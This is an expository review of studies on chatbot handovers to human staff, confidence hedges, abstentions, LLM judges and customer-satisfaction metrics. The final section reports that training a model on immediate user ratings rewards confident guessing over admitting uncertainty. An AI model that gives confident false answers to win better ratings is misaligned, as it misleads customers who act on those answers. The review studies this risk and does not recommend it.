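|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' model | 7, 9, 10, 12 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Rival model | 10, 12 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Invented detector | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The invented detector gets a perfect score even though it waits until the customer has given up on the chatbot. Liu and colleagues wanted the score to reward finding every due point, but their formula doesn't do that. Scoring each due point by its best flag and then averaging those scores would give the invented detector 0.34 and their own model 1.00. In a live system, the conversation passes to a person at the first flag, so it would be simpler still to compare that flag with the first due point. By that measure, the invented detector would be five messages late.

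### Disagreement about when a handover was due

Any such score depends on the people who marked the due points. Researchers usually report their agreement as kappa:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

where o is the share of items on which the annotators agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Liu and colleagues' experts reached a kappa of 0.92 on clothing chats and 0.89 on make-up chats, which is very high. Their labelling rules named fairly visible events, such as a repeated message. Agreement that a message was a repeat doesn't show that a transfer at that point would have helped the customer.

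People agree less when they have to judge a state of mind. In Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' data, for example, agreement on frustration was 0.48. In *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026), annotators listened to patients on the phone with a clinical voice agent and could play the surrounding turns for context. They were unanimous on 78.5% of turns about whether the speaker was frustrated. They agreed about as well on single words as on long turns, so hearing more speech from the same person doesn't seem to help annotators agree.

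*SCOPE* separates whether a handover was warranted, which depends on the whole conversation, from whether the system handed over, which can be read from its last reply. Annotators can disagree even about the second. In *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), three annotators judged whether AI agents with conflicting information had escalated the problem in their final answers. They agreed on 85.3% of the answers (kappa 0.63), and GPT-5 matched their majority on 72%. The sample favoured hard cases, so agreement on ordinary answers is probably higher.

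A shop that uses such labels should have several people mark the same conversations and keep each person's vote. If two of the three would have transferred the customer at message 7 and the third at message 9, a detector that flags message 8 has hardly made a mistake.

### Simulated customers

Developers often test a system on customers played by another language model, which is cheap and puts no real customers at risk. But testing handovers requires customers who lose patience, and simulated ones rarely do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers volunteer names, order numbers and dates at the start, cooperate through the agent's errors and never express real frustration. Agents succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with human users and on up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

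A fixed correction for this optimism wouldn't work, because simulations can also be too pessimistic. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. Simulation overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. Replacing the model that played the customer changed success rates by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated users were least like speakers of Indian English and African American English, so a shop that tuned its handovers on simulations could serve these customers worst.

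Better simulators can be convincing. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), people with at least two years in the service industry rated 200 simulated complaints and gave them an average of 4.12 out of 5 for realism. In about 95% of ratings, they also judged that the customer ended the conversation at a valid point. The simulator is therefore useful for finding faults in a system's replies, but it provides weaker evidence about timing, because each dialogue can be plausible even if the simulated customers as a group are calmer than real ones. Paid human testers have a similar limitation. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues saw frequent requests to speak to a person in their real conversations and almost none in dialogues recorded in a lab, where nobody needed the appointment.

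### Human and model judges at a large bank

Experts cannot read millions of conversations, so many companies use a language model as a judge. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank checks such judges. For an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, three analysts labelled each sampled conversation, and their majority vote counted as the correct label. The researchers first gave the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, a short handwritten prompt. They then used a stronger model to rewrite the prompt based on the judge's errors and the analysts' written explanations.

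| What the judge checks | Accuracy of always choosing the commoner label | Handwritten prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Verification of the customer's input | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Check of the delivery data | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Concise replies | 51% | 74% | 77% |

With the handwritten prompt, the judge was less accurate than always giving the same answer on one check, and barely more accurate on another. The rewritten prompt improved its accuracy on all four checks, but the judge still disagreed with the analysts on 11% to 27% of conversations. Gupta and colleagues report narrow margins of error, but these reflect variation across repeated runs of the process, and some test sets were small. The test set for the check on customer input held about 27 conversations, so 89% accuracy means the judge agreed with the analysts on about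 24 of them.

The researchers also measured how well seven models agreed with one another on the card-reissue check. With the handwritten prompt, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had a kappa of zero, because the smaller model gave every conversation the same label. With the rewritten prompt, their kappa was 0.75, and the kappa between GPT-5 and o3 was 0.95. The higher agreement shows that the instructions had become clear, but models can also agree on a wrong label. GPT-4.1-mini's 82% accuracy on a check with nearly balanced labels corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.64 with the analysts.

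An imperfect judge can still help to choose between versions of a system, because many of its errors average out over a large sample. Nubank ran 11 versions of the card-delivery agent with real customers. Versions in which the judges found fewer failures tended to get higher satisfaction scores and to solve more cases without staff. This is better evidence that the judges are useful than their agreement with one another, although it comes from a single kind of request. It also provides little evidence about handovers, since none of the checks for this agent covers whether a transfer came at the right time.

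### The share of conversations kept from staff

Businesses commonly judge a support system by containment, the share of conversations that never reach staff. This figure rises with every missed handover and falls with every warranted one. A customer who believes a wrong answer about a warranty counts as a success, as does one who gives up and closes the chat. The figure can also change sharply when a company replaces its model, since the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested escalate at very different levels of confidence.

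Nubank's self-service rate is stricter, because it counts only problems that customers resolve without an employee. Gupta and colleagues warn that it usually trades off against satisfaction. A company can raise its satisfaction score by transferring difficult cases and frustrated customers to staff. This effect is especially strong at Nubank because it surveys customers of the AI agent and of staff separately, so an angry customer who is transferred no longer lowers the agent's score. But a higher self-service rate can also reflect a real improvement. The card-delivery agent's rate rose by 29 points after changes that included letting it reissue cards, a task that had been a common reason for handovers.

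Repeat contacts reveal some of the failures that containment misses. Wang and colleagues count a repeat contact when a customer contacts Alibaba again about the same issue within seven days, which happened after 43% of the 680,676 chats in their study. The next table applies this measure to the shop's 1,000 conversations, assuming two in three customers with an unsolved problem come back.

| | System hands over 400 | System keeps all 1,000 |
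|---|---|---|
| Kept from staff | 60% | 100% |
| Solved by the system or staff | 82% | 70% |
| Customers who contact the shop again | 12% | 20% |

The repeat contacts suggest that the shop should keep handovers, although containment alone would favour abolishing them. This holds only if the shop counts repeat contacts across all conversations, including those that staff handled. If it counted only the system's own cases, it would again be comparing easy cases with hard ones.

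Returning customers also add to the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that AI can lengthen the average wait even when it reduces the human time spent on each task, for example if its work needs a lot of checking or correction. In a simple queueing model, if each contact has the same chance p of leading to another, a problem takes 1/(1 − p) contacts on average. At 43%, the average is 1.75. A shop that counts each contact separately could record one unsolved problem as two contained conversations.

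Counting repeat contacts misses the third of dissatisfied customers in the example who never return, and it includes people who come back only to ask whether a refund has arrived. Experts therefore need to read a sample of the conversations the system kept. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports such a review for a customer support agent. Experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the new version's conversations, compared with 25.9% for the control version. In a separate check of segments, they found critical errors in 0.7%. After the launch, the share of automated conversations rose from 80.8% to between 84.4% and 87.8%, while average satisfaction stayed between 4.08 and 4.10. Together with the low error rates, this rise in automation is much more convincing than a containment figure alone would be.

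## How people act on stated confidence

A customer who reads "I think we refund the delivery fee" can accept the answer, check the terms or ask for a person. Better confidence estimates help only if they lead customers to accept more right answers or fewer wrong ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, distinguishes reliance, which means accepting an answer, from trust, which is an attitude. A customer may distrust the system and still follow its answer because the queue for staff is long.

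### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong answers and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. Professionals often under-rely. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports 1,384 cases in which a dermatologist was wrong and the AI's advice was right. The dermatologists switched to the right answer in 10% of these cases.

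Laypeople can rely too little on an AI even when they are told how accurate it is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37% of a set of hard questions right alone and 50% after seeing an AI's answers. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that figure held for these questions, participants would have scored much higher by copying every answer. Explanations from the AI didn't raise accuracy further.

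Over-reliance is the greater worry with chatbots, because people who read a model's ordinary answers can barely tell which ones are wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 122 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. Participants saw the answer and the model's explanation, but not its internal confidence. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and the questions came from exams and trivia quizzes. The models' token-based confidence had an AUROC of 75% to 78%, while the readers' estimates reached only 59% to 60%. On the exam questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not measurably better at spotting mistakes.

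In a second experiment with 179 people, the models wrote that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", in replies that ranged from about nine words to more than 100. Readers' confidence followed the wording but also rose with length. Readers were no better at finding mistakes with the long replies (AUROC of 54%) than with a bare sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A" (57%). A shop's system that explains its refund policy in a paragraph may therefore seem more reliable than one that answers in a line.

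Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Yet the readers' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

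### Hedges when people can check

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look for answers in any source. Three groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these groups saw plain replies. The other two saw hedges on half the replies, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges without regard to whether the reply was right.

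| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replies | 81% | 64% |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the system and raised the accuracy of their answers. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. People who saw either kind of hedge did no better than people without AI, who searched the web for nearly every question. On the questions that the system got wrong, people without AI were right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for those who saw replies without hedges. People who saw these replies relied on the system far too much, although the problem looks worse with a system that is wrong half the time than it would with a more accurate one.

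Hedges placed at random improved accuracy, partly because they prompted people to check the replies. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged replies and 23% of the others. Their accuracy was also about as high on replies without a hedge (74%) as on those with one (76%), so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful throughout.

How much a hedge lowers reliance depends on what else the reply contains. When Zhou and colleagues tested phrases in a simulated trivia task, 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants agreed with 73% of the replies that began with a first-person hedge. Those replies also gave an explanation and links, whereas people in the trivia task had little to judge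 besides the phrase. Tests of phrases alone probably overstate how much a hedge would change people's decisions in a chat.

### Percentages, labels and highlighted words

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more precise than a hedge. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. A customer who read "85%" that way would have no reason to look at the shop's terms. Several participants switched between meanings during the interview.

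Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 adults in the United States. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons alone, source icons with a confident or doubtful sentence, or nothing extra. Right and wrong answers were equally likely to carry high confidence.

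Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Whether the answer was right made about the same difference (3.77 compared with 3.62), even though the wrong drug dose was five times the right one. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, correctness had a very large effect on trust, and the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect.

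These results are weak evidence against confidence labels. Once people know that an answer is wrong, an estimate of its chance of being right tells them nothing more, so the label's effect should disappear. Participants also made no decision and saw only one answer, so they could not learn whether the labels were accurate. The experiment does show that a label makes little difference to a first impression.

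More detailed displays can change behaviour without improving decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 graduates eight medical questions with replies from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole reply. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each (relation-level uncertainty). The fourth saw each word shaded by its token probability, with darker red for less probable words.

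| Display | Agreed with the model | Opened a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| One score | 66% | no clear change | no clear change | 62% |
| Score per argument | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Shading per word | 73% | no clear change | no clear change | 65% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Word shading raised agreement by about six points on both right and wrong replies, so it made people more accepting in general. This may be because token probabilities reflect how predictable the wording is. A false statement in standard medical phrasing can have very little red shading.

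The diagram of arguments made people check less. One participant saw no need to verify the reply because the tool had summarised all the key information. Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect with clarifying questions. In both cases, users may have relied on the system because it seemed thorough, instead of checking for themselves.

Villavicencio and colleagues calculated the scores differently for each display, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these differences. Their results are compatible with Kim and colleagues', although both studies used hard medical questions. Kim and colleagues put an explicit "I'm not sure" on half the replies, including about half the wrong ones. The scores in Villavicencio and colleagues' later experiment came from the model itself, and such scores often stay high when the model is wrong.

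### Hedges on the right moves and on the wrong ones

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether it matters which answers carry a hedge. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks one from 24, many of which look alike. The person can't see which piece the model chose. They had 210 people in the United Kingdom read these exchanges and decide whether to accept each move or step in. Only 36% of the moves were right.

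| What the reader saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ordinary message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Ordinary message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the ordinary message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description of the move helped a good deal, even without a confidence estimate, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. The shop's system could be similarly precise by writing "I'll cancel the order with express delivery" instead of "I'll cancel your order".

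For the third row, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%. A deployed system has no answer key, so the fourth row is closer to what a developer could build. In that row, a move was hedged whenever the model's stated probabilities were spread widely over the pieces.

Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong moves, which is only slightly better than hedging at random, since 64% of all the moves were wrong. The model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 50% on these moves, which is no better than chance. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Acceptance of the hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%, though this figure comes from only 13 moves, and the researchers didn't test it separately.

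Part of the problem was that the model's uncertainty didn't respond to one of the main causes of its errors. It rose when the instructions were vague, but hardly changed when the researchers added similar-looking pieces, even though these raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. The model tended to choose one of the look-alikes with almost as much confidence as when it chose the right piece.

Better calibration wouldn't have fixed this. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that people learn to recalibrate an AI's confidence through repeated experience. But as with the constant-70% system in the first section, recalibrating can't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that better discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training. How well a system discriminates therefore limits how much users can gain from its hedges, however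 well they understand them.

### How well targeted a hedge has to be

A simple calculation helps to explain why random hedges worked in one experiment and slightly better ones failed in another. Suppose a hedge lowers the acceptance of right answers by u points and of wrong answers by v points, and a share h of all hedges falls on wrong answers. If rejecting a right answer does k times as much harm as accepting a wrong one, the hedges do more good than harm when

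h > ku / (ku + v)

The table applies this to the published figures, with both errors equally harmful (k = 1).

| Hedge | Drop for right answers (u) | Drop for wrong answers (v) | Share needed | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, first person | 3.0 points | 8.4 points | 26% | 50% |
| Medical questions, impersonal | 11.7 points | 15.2 points | 43% | 50% |
| Puzzle, model's own hedges | 38 points | 16 points | 70% | 69% |

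The drops are rough estimates from exploratory analyses, but they fit the results. In the medical experiment, a needless hedge did little harm because people could look up the answer and find that the system had been right. In the puzzle, people could not see the piece, so they had trouble dismissing a needless hedge on a correct move.

Poelitz and colleagues' conclusion that the model's own hedges can do more harm than good also depends on how much harm a needless interruption does. Some readers who didn't accept a correct move only wanted the model to explain or verify it, which might take one extra message. If that does a quarter as much harm as an accepted mistake, the same ratio as the shop's cost for a handover to its cost for a wrong answer, the share needed falls from 70% to 37%. The model's hedges would then be worthwhile, but so would random ones, because most of the moves were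 wrong.

A good customer-service system, by contrast, might get 90% of its answers right. Random hedges would then fall on wrong answers only 10% of the time, well below every share in the table. For half of its hedges to fall on wrong answers, the system would have to hedge wrong answers at nine times the rate of right ones. The more accurate a system is, the better its discrimination has to be for its hedges to help.

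People may partly make up for poor signals by taking more care when the stakes are high. Warren and colleagues' participants rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, whatever indicator they saw. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in which 11% of users described consciously adjusting their trust to the situation. Such self-reports probably overstate how much people check. Kim and colleagues' participants said they had used the system's links for 64% to 72% of replies, but they clicked one for only 31% to 35%.

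Hedging some answers can also make the others look safer. In the puzzle, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the model's own hedges missed, up from 56%, though this rise could be chance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of medical studies, describes an experiment in which showing an AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI was highly certain. The shop's confident mistake about the warranty carries the same risk, because customers used to seeing "I think" on doubtful answers may check a plain "yes" even less than before.

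## What hedges, refusals and handovers do to user satisfaction

A shop that makes its dialogue system more cautious may get fewer wrong answers but lower ratings. Customers usually rate a reply right after reading it, before they can find out whether it is true. A customer who gets a confident but false "yes, we refund the delivery fee" may therefore rate it highly and come back angry when the refund doesn't arrive.

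### Correct answers, false answers and no answer

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared people's reactions to correct answers, false answers and abstentions, which they call refusals. Each of 599 people in the United States read 18 everyday questions, such as whether tap water is safe to drink, and watched a reply to each one appear as if a chatbot were typing it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct and a false answer to each question in advance.

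One group saw nine correct and nine false answers. In the other four groups, the system declined two or four of the 18 questions, and half of its remaining answers were false. Two of these groups saw only "I'm unable to answer that question." The other two also read a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted. When it declined, the system never suggested another source, asked a question or offered to connect the user to a person.

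The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column weights the averages by the number of replies of each kind.

| Questions declined | Reason given | Correct answers | False answers | Abstentions | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| 2 of 18 | no | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| 2 of 18 | yes | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
| 4 of 18 | no | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
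| 4 of 18 | yes | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

People preferred false answers to abstentions by at least a full point, although they had some sense of which answers were false. They rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.9 or 4.0 out of 5 and that of false ones at 3.1 or 3.2. The ratings for false answers are slightly above the middle of the scale, so people seem to prefer an answer they half believe to no answer, but this doesn't show that they prefer answers they know to be wrong.

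When the system declined two questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with an abstention by 0.68 points. When it declined four, the gain was only 0.18 and could be chance. People who saw four abstentions read each of the two reasons twice, so the reasons may have started to look like stock phrases. The study compared only two rates of abstention, so it's unclear at what rate the benefit fades.

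Nahar and colleagues found no sign that declining some questions makes a system's other answers more believable. People rated those answers as no more accurate, and the system as no more confident in them, than people did when the system never declined. But half of the remaining answers were false in every group, so declining questions hadn't made the system more reliable, and participants had no reason to trust it more. Users might still learn to trust a system that declines mostly the questions it would get wrong.

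The abstentions also had little effect on people's opinion of the system as a whole. After the 18 questions, participants rated how well words such as "competent", "trustworthy" and "useful" described it, and whether they would use it again. The systems that declined questions scored 0.09 points lower on average, which could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which systems that withheld uncertain predictions seemed as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made a prediction. However, nobody in the new experiment needed the answers, and a customer waiting for a refund may be less forgiving.

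### Hedged advice

A hedged reply contains an answer, so it should disappoint people less than an abstention, but it may still lower satisfaction. In Nahar and colleagues' data, people tended to be more satisfied with replies that seemed more confident, with an average correlation of 0.56. The link also held among correct answers alone, so differences in correctness don't fully explain it.

In a 2025 experiment by Xu, Song and Lee, 156 people played Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice from a language model. The advice was worded plainly, with added certainty ("I'm sure that") or with added doubt ("It could be"). Adding either certainty or doubt lowered satisfaction, trust and performance in the game compared with plain advice, however accurate the model was.

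In this experiment, the level of doubt depended on a participant's group, not on whether the advice was correct, so "It could be" appeared on good and bad advice alike. Hedges like this make all advice vaguer without helping players spot mistakes. The result is a good argument against hedging everything, but we can learn little from it about hedges that appear mainly on wrong answers.

The closest evidence on such hedges comes from the puzzle game in the previous section. When Poelitz and colleagues used the answer key to hedge only wrong moves, people thought the model was 50 points less confident in those moves and judged them 17 points less likely to be correct. They didn't measure satisfaction, but any annoyance from the hedges would have been about moves that people were better off questioning. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, even untargeted first-person hedges made people's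 own answers more accurate.

Nahar and colleagues cite research in which people did not necessarily react badly to human advisers who expressed uncertainty. A shop could test whether the same holds for its dialogue system by showing a random half of its customers hedged versions of low-confidence answers and the other half plain versions of the same answers. It would need to ask for a rating immediately and again after the customer knows the outcome.

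### Reactions to clarifying questions

Clarifying questions seem to please people, at least when the questions are good. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people whose assistant first asked two questions rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who got an answer straight away. They also felt the assistant better understood their requirements (5.4 against 4.9). They found the questions useful, and few thought answering them took much extra effort.

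Some of this satisfaction was justified. The questions revealed what people wanted, and the share of answers they asked to change for reasons of taste fell from 19% to 11%. But people also felt less need to double-check, and they accepted 52% of faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% without questions.

People missed mistakes more often in the parts of a task that the assistant had asked them about. They accepted 60% of answers with a mistake in one of those parts, and 43% of answers with a mistake elsewhere. In one task, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it personally or have someone else do it, and followed that preference, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Seeing their own choice in the answer may have convinced people that the assistant had dealt with that part of the task.

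All participants rated their satisfaction before the researchers explained the mistakes. They gave the 5.3 to an assistant that had broken a stated requirement in two of the three answers each person received. A shop that relied on this score would conclude that it should ask more questions, without noticing that more wrong answers were getting through.

The researchers had also chosen the best of three candidate questions for each part of a task. Poor or repeated questions could have the opposite effect. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Bother Me Again?* that repeated questions and needless confirmations burden users even when an assistant completes the task. How often an assistant should ask also depends on the situation. Someone may let an assistant act alone at work but want to approve a message to their family.

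Li and colleagues tested whether assistants could learn such preferences over 99 sessions with each of four simulated users. Assistants with any of three memory systems that search past conversations chose the preferred behaviour no more often than an assistant without memory. An assistant with a fourth system, which stores notes in files, did better but applied preferences in settings where they didn't belong. A shop therefore can't yet rely on its system to learn which customers like to be asked, although real customers may give clearer signals than simulated ones.

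### Alibaba's field experiment

The best evidence on handovers comes from customers of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. In August 2024, Alibaba gave a random 302 of 647 customer-service workers an AI agent that could handle certain standard problems. These workers supervised the agent in chats about those problems ("AI-eligible" chats) and took over when necessary. They handled all other chats themselves. The remaining 345 workers had no AI agent. Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats from the study.

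Customers could rate each chat from 1 to 5. The table shows how results changed for workers with the agent relative to the other workers.

| Chats | Share of all chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-eligible | 6% | 15% shorter | +2.3 points | −0.412 |
| Other | 94% | 2% shorter | +0.2 points | +0.091 |
| All | 100% | 3% shorter | +0.3 points | +0.055 |

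The agent was randomly assigned to workers, so the fall of 0.412 points is good evidence that the arrangement itself lowered ratings. Allowing for the margin of error, the fall was between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. Only 17% of chats received a rating, but the share was similar for both groups of workers, so a difference in who responded probably doesn't explain the fall.

The increases in repeat contact in the table could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on whether customers' problems were solved. This conclusion may be slightly too favourable for the AI-eligible chats, because an alternative analysis by the hour found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points.

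Ratings of the other chats rose, apparently because the workers could give them more attention. They switched to another customer less often and spent about six seconds less per chat away from the conversation. Customers with routine problems became less satisfied and the much larger group with unusual problems became slightly more satisfied, so the overall average barely changed.

### Four kinds of ending

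Wang and colleagues divided the agent's chats by how they ended to see which ones accounted for the fall. A technical handover occurred when monitoring software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities, and an emotional handover occurred when it detected frustration or doubts about the service. In the other chats, a worker stepped in before the software raised an alarm, or nobody stepped in.

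The researchers paired each of 11,069 chats with a similar one that a worker without the agent had handled from start to finish.

| Ending | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handover | 44% | 21% longer | +0.4 points | −0.007 |
| Emotional handover | 9% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | 10% longer | −3.2 points | −0.524 |
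| No handover | 35% | 48% shorter | −0.6 points | −0.858 |

Among the changes in repeat contact, only the six-point rise after emotional handovers is clearly more than chance. The durations in the table differ from the published percentages (19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and 64.6%) because Wang and colleagues read those percentages directly from a model of the logarithm of duration, and the table converts them into actual changes.

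These comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomised result. The chats were matched on things known by the start, such as the topic, the worker's record and the tone of the customer's first message, but frustration developed later. Some customers who became frustrated with the agent would also have been hard to please with a person, whereas many customers in the matched chats were easygoing. The fall of 0.928 points therefore probably overstates the damage done by the agent and the late handover.

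For chats without a handover, the bias probably runs the other way. The monitoring software and the workers had removed many of the difficult conversations, so those left to the agent should have been easier than average, but their ratings still fell by 0.858 points.

Weighting the four changes in rating by their share of the chats gives an average fall of 0.45 points, close to the randomised estimate of 0.412. Chats without a handover account for about two-thirds of that fall, and emotional handovers for less than a fifth. This split could be wrong even though the totals are close, but it suggests that Alibaba had more to gain from improving the ordinary AI chats than from fixing the worst ones.

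### Why late handovers went worst

Technical handovers took longer but didn't lower ratings, so customers don't seem to mind the handover itself. Promptly transferring the shop's delivery-fee question might take a few minutes of staff time without lowering satisfaction.

Emotional handovers came much later in the chat, after frustration had built up. By a rough calculation from the averages, these customers had exchanged about seven rounds of messages with the agent before a person joined, compared with about three for technical handovers and between three and four when a worker stepped in early.

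An example in the study's appendix shows that a worker can still solve a customer's problem after a few rounds of chat. A customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The agent first guessed at a different problem, then told the customer that nothing was wrong with the refund. A worker took over after the third round. When the customer asked, "Where is my money?", the worker found a service fee missing from the refund request and paid back the rest. The customer ended the chat with thanks.

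Workers also seemed to put less effort into chats that reached them after customers had become frustrated. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after the other kinds of handover. A language model rated the workers as proactive in 44% of these transcripts, compared with 57% or 58% of the others, but rated their empathy about the same. Wang and colleagues suspect that workers gave up on customers they thought they couldn't win back. The pay scheme may have contributed, because workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled alone, whereas pay for AI-eligible chats depended on volume.

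One fewer message seems unlikely to explain most of a drop of nearly a point. Workers who take over after seven failed rounds also have a harder job, and the matching can't separate that difficulty from low effort. The better results when workers stepped in early have a similar weakness, since workers may have chosen chats they thought they could save. A company could test whether earlier handovers help by making its frustration detector more sensitive for a random half of customers.

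### Why ratings fell without a handover

Chats that the agent handled alone were about half as long as similar chats with a worker, but ratings fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the agent's style of communication, because the agent and the workers both followed standard procedures and customers were equally likely to come back within a week.

Style is a plausible explanation, but repeat contact doesn't count customers who believe a wrong answer or give up. Some customers may also have rated the agent lower because they wanted a person. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the agent give the same solutions in a worker's words.

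The result also comes from a system that Alibaba developed in May 2024, and later systems may satisfy customers more. For example, satisfaction held steady when the more recent support agent described in the section on measuring handovers took on a larger share of conversations.

### Satisfaction now and later

Users gave all these ratings soon after the reply or the conversation, so they don't reflect the harm a false answer can cause later, such as when a customer cancels an order and the refund doesn't include the delivery fee. Nahar and colleagues' averages can be used to estimate how much this matters.

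Let g be the share of false answers that customers eventually discover, and suppose that a customer who discovers one lowers the rating to 1. A false answer then earns, on average,

F = 2.99(1 − g) + g

If the system has a probability p of being right, answering earns 3.77p + (1 − p)F. An alternative that earns A gives higher satisfaction when

p < (A − F) / (3.77 − F)

The table shows this threshold for an abstention without a reason (1.23), an abstention with a reason (1.91) and a prompt handover (an invented rating of 3.3).

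| False answers that customers discover | Abstention without a reason | Abstention with a reason | Prompt handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never better | never better | 40% |
| 50% | never better | never better | 74% |
| 75% | never better | 18% | 79% |
| 100% | 8% | 33% | 83% |

On the immediate ratings in the first row, answering gives higher satisfaction than abstaining even when the system's answer is certain to be wrong. Even if customers discover every mistake, abstaining with a reason gives higher satisfaction than answering only when confidence is below 33%. The shop's own costs led to a handover threshold of 75%.

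Part of the gap comes from the rating scale, which stops at 1. Neither a customer who loses a delivery fee nor a patient who takes the wrong dose can give a lower rating, so even a delayed rating understates serious harm. The quality of the alternative makes a larger difference in the table. After a prompt handover, the customer may still get an answer, which justifies a fairly high threshold even if customers discover only half of the mistakes.

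A shop can estimate later satisfaction by asking for a second rating once the customer knows the outcome, such as after a refund arrives. Fewer people will reply, and those who still believe a wrong answer will rate it highly, so the second survey can't replace expert checks of the answers.

### The danger of training on ratings

A model trained on immediate ratings learns to guess. Nahar and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One reply names State College, which is wrong, and the other states that the model is not confident enough to answer. A person who suspects that the first reply is wrong may still prefer it, and preference training then rewards the guess. This adds to the reward models' bias against hedges, which earlier sections described.

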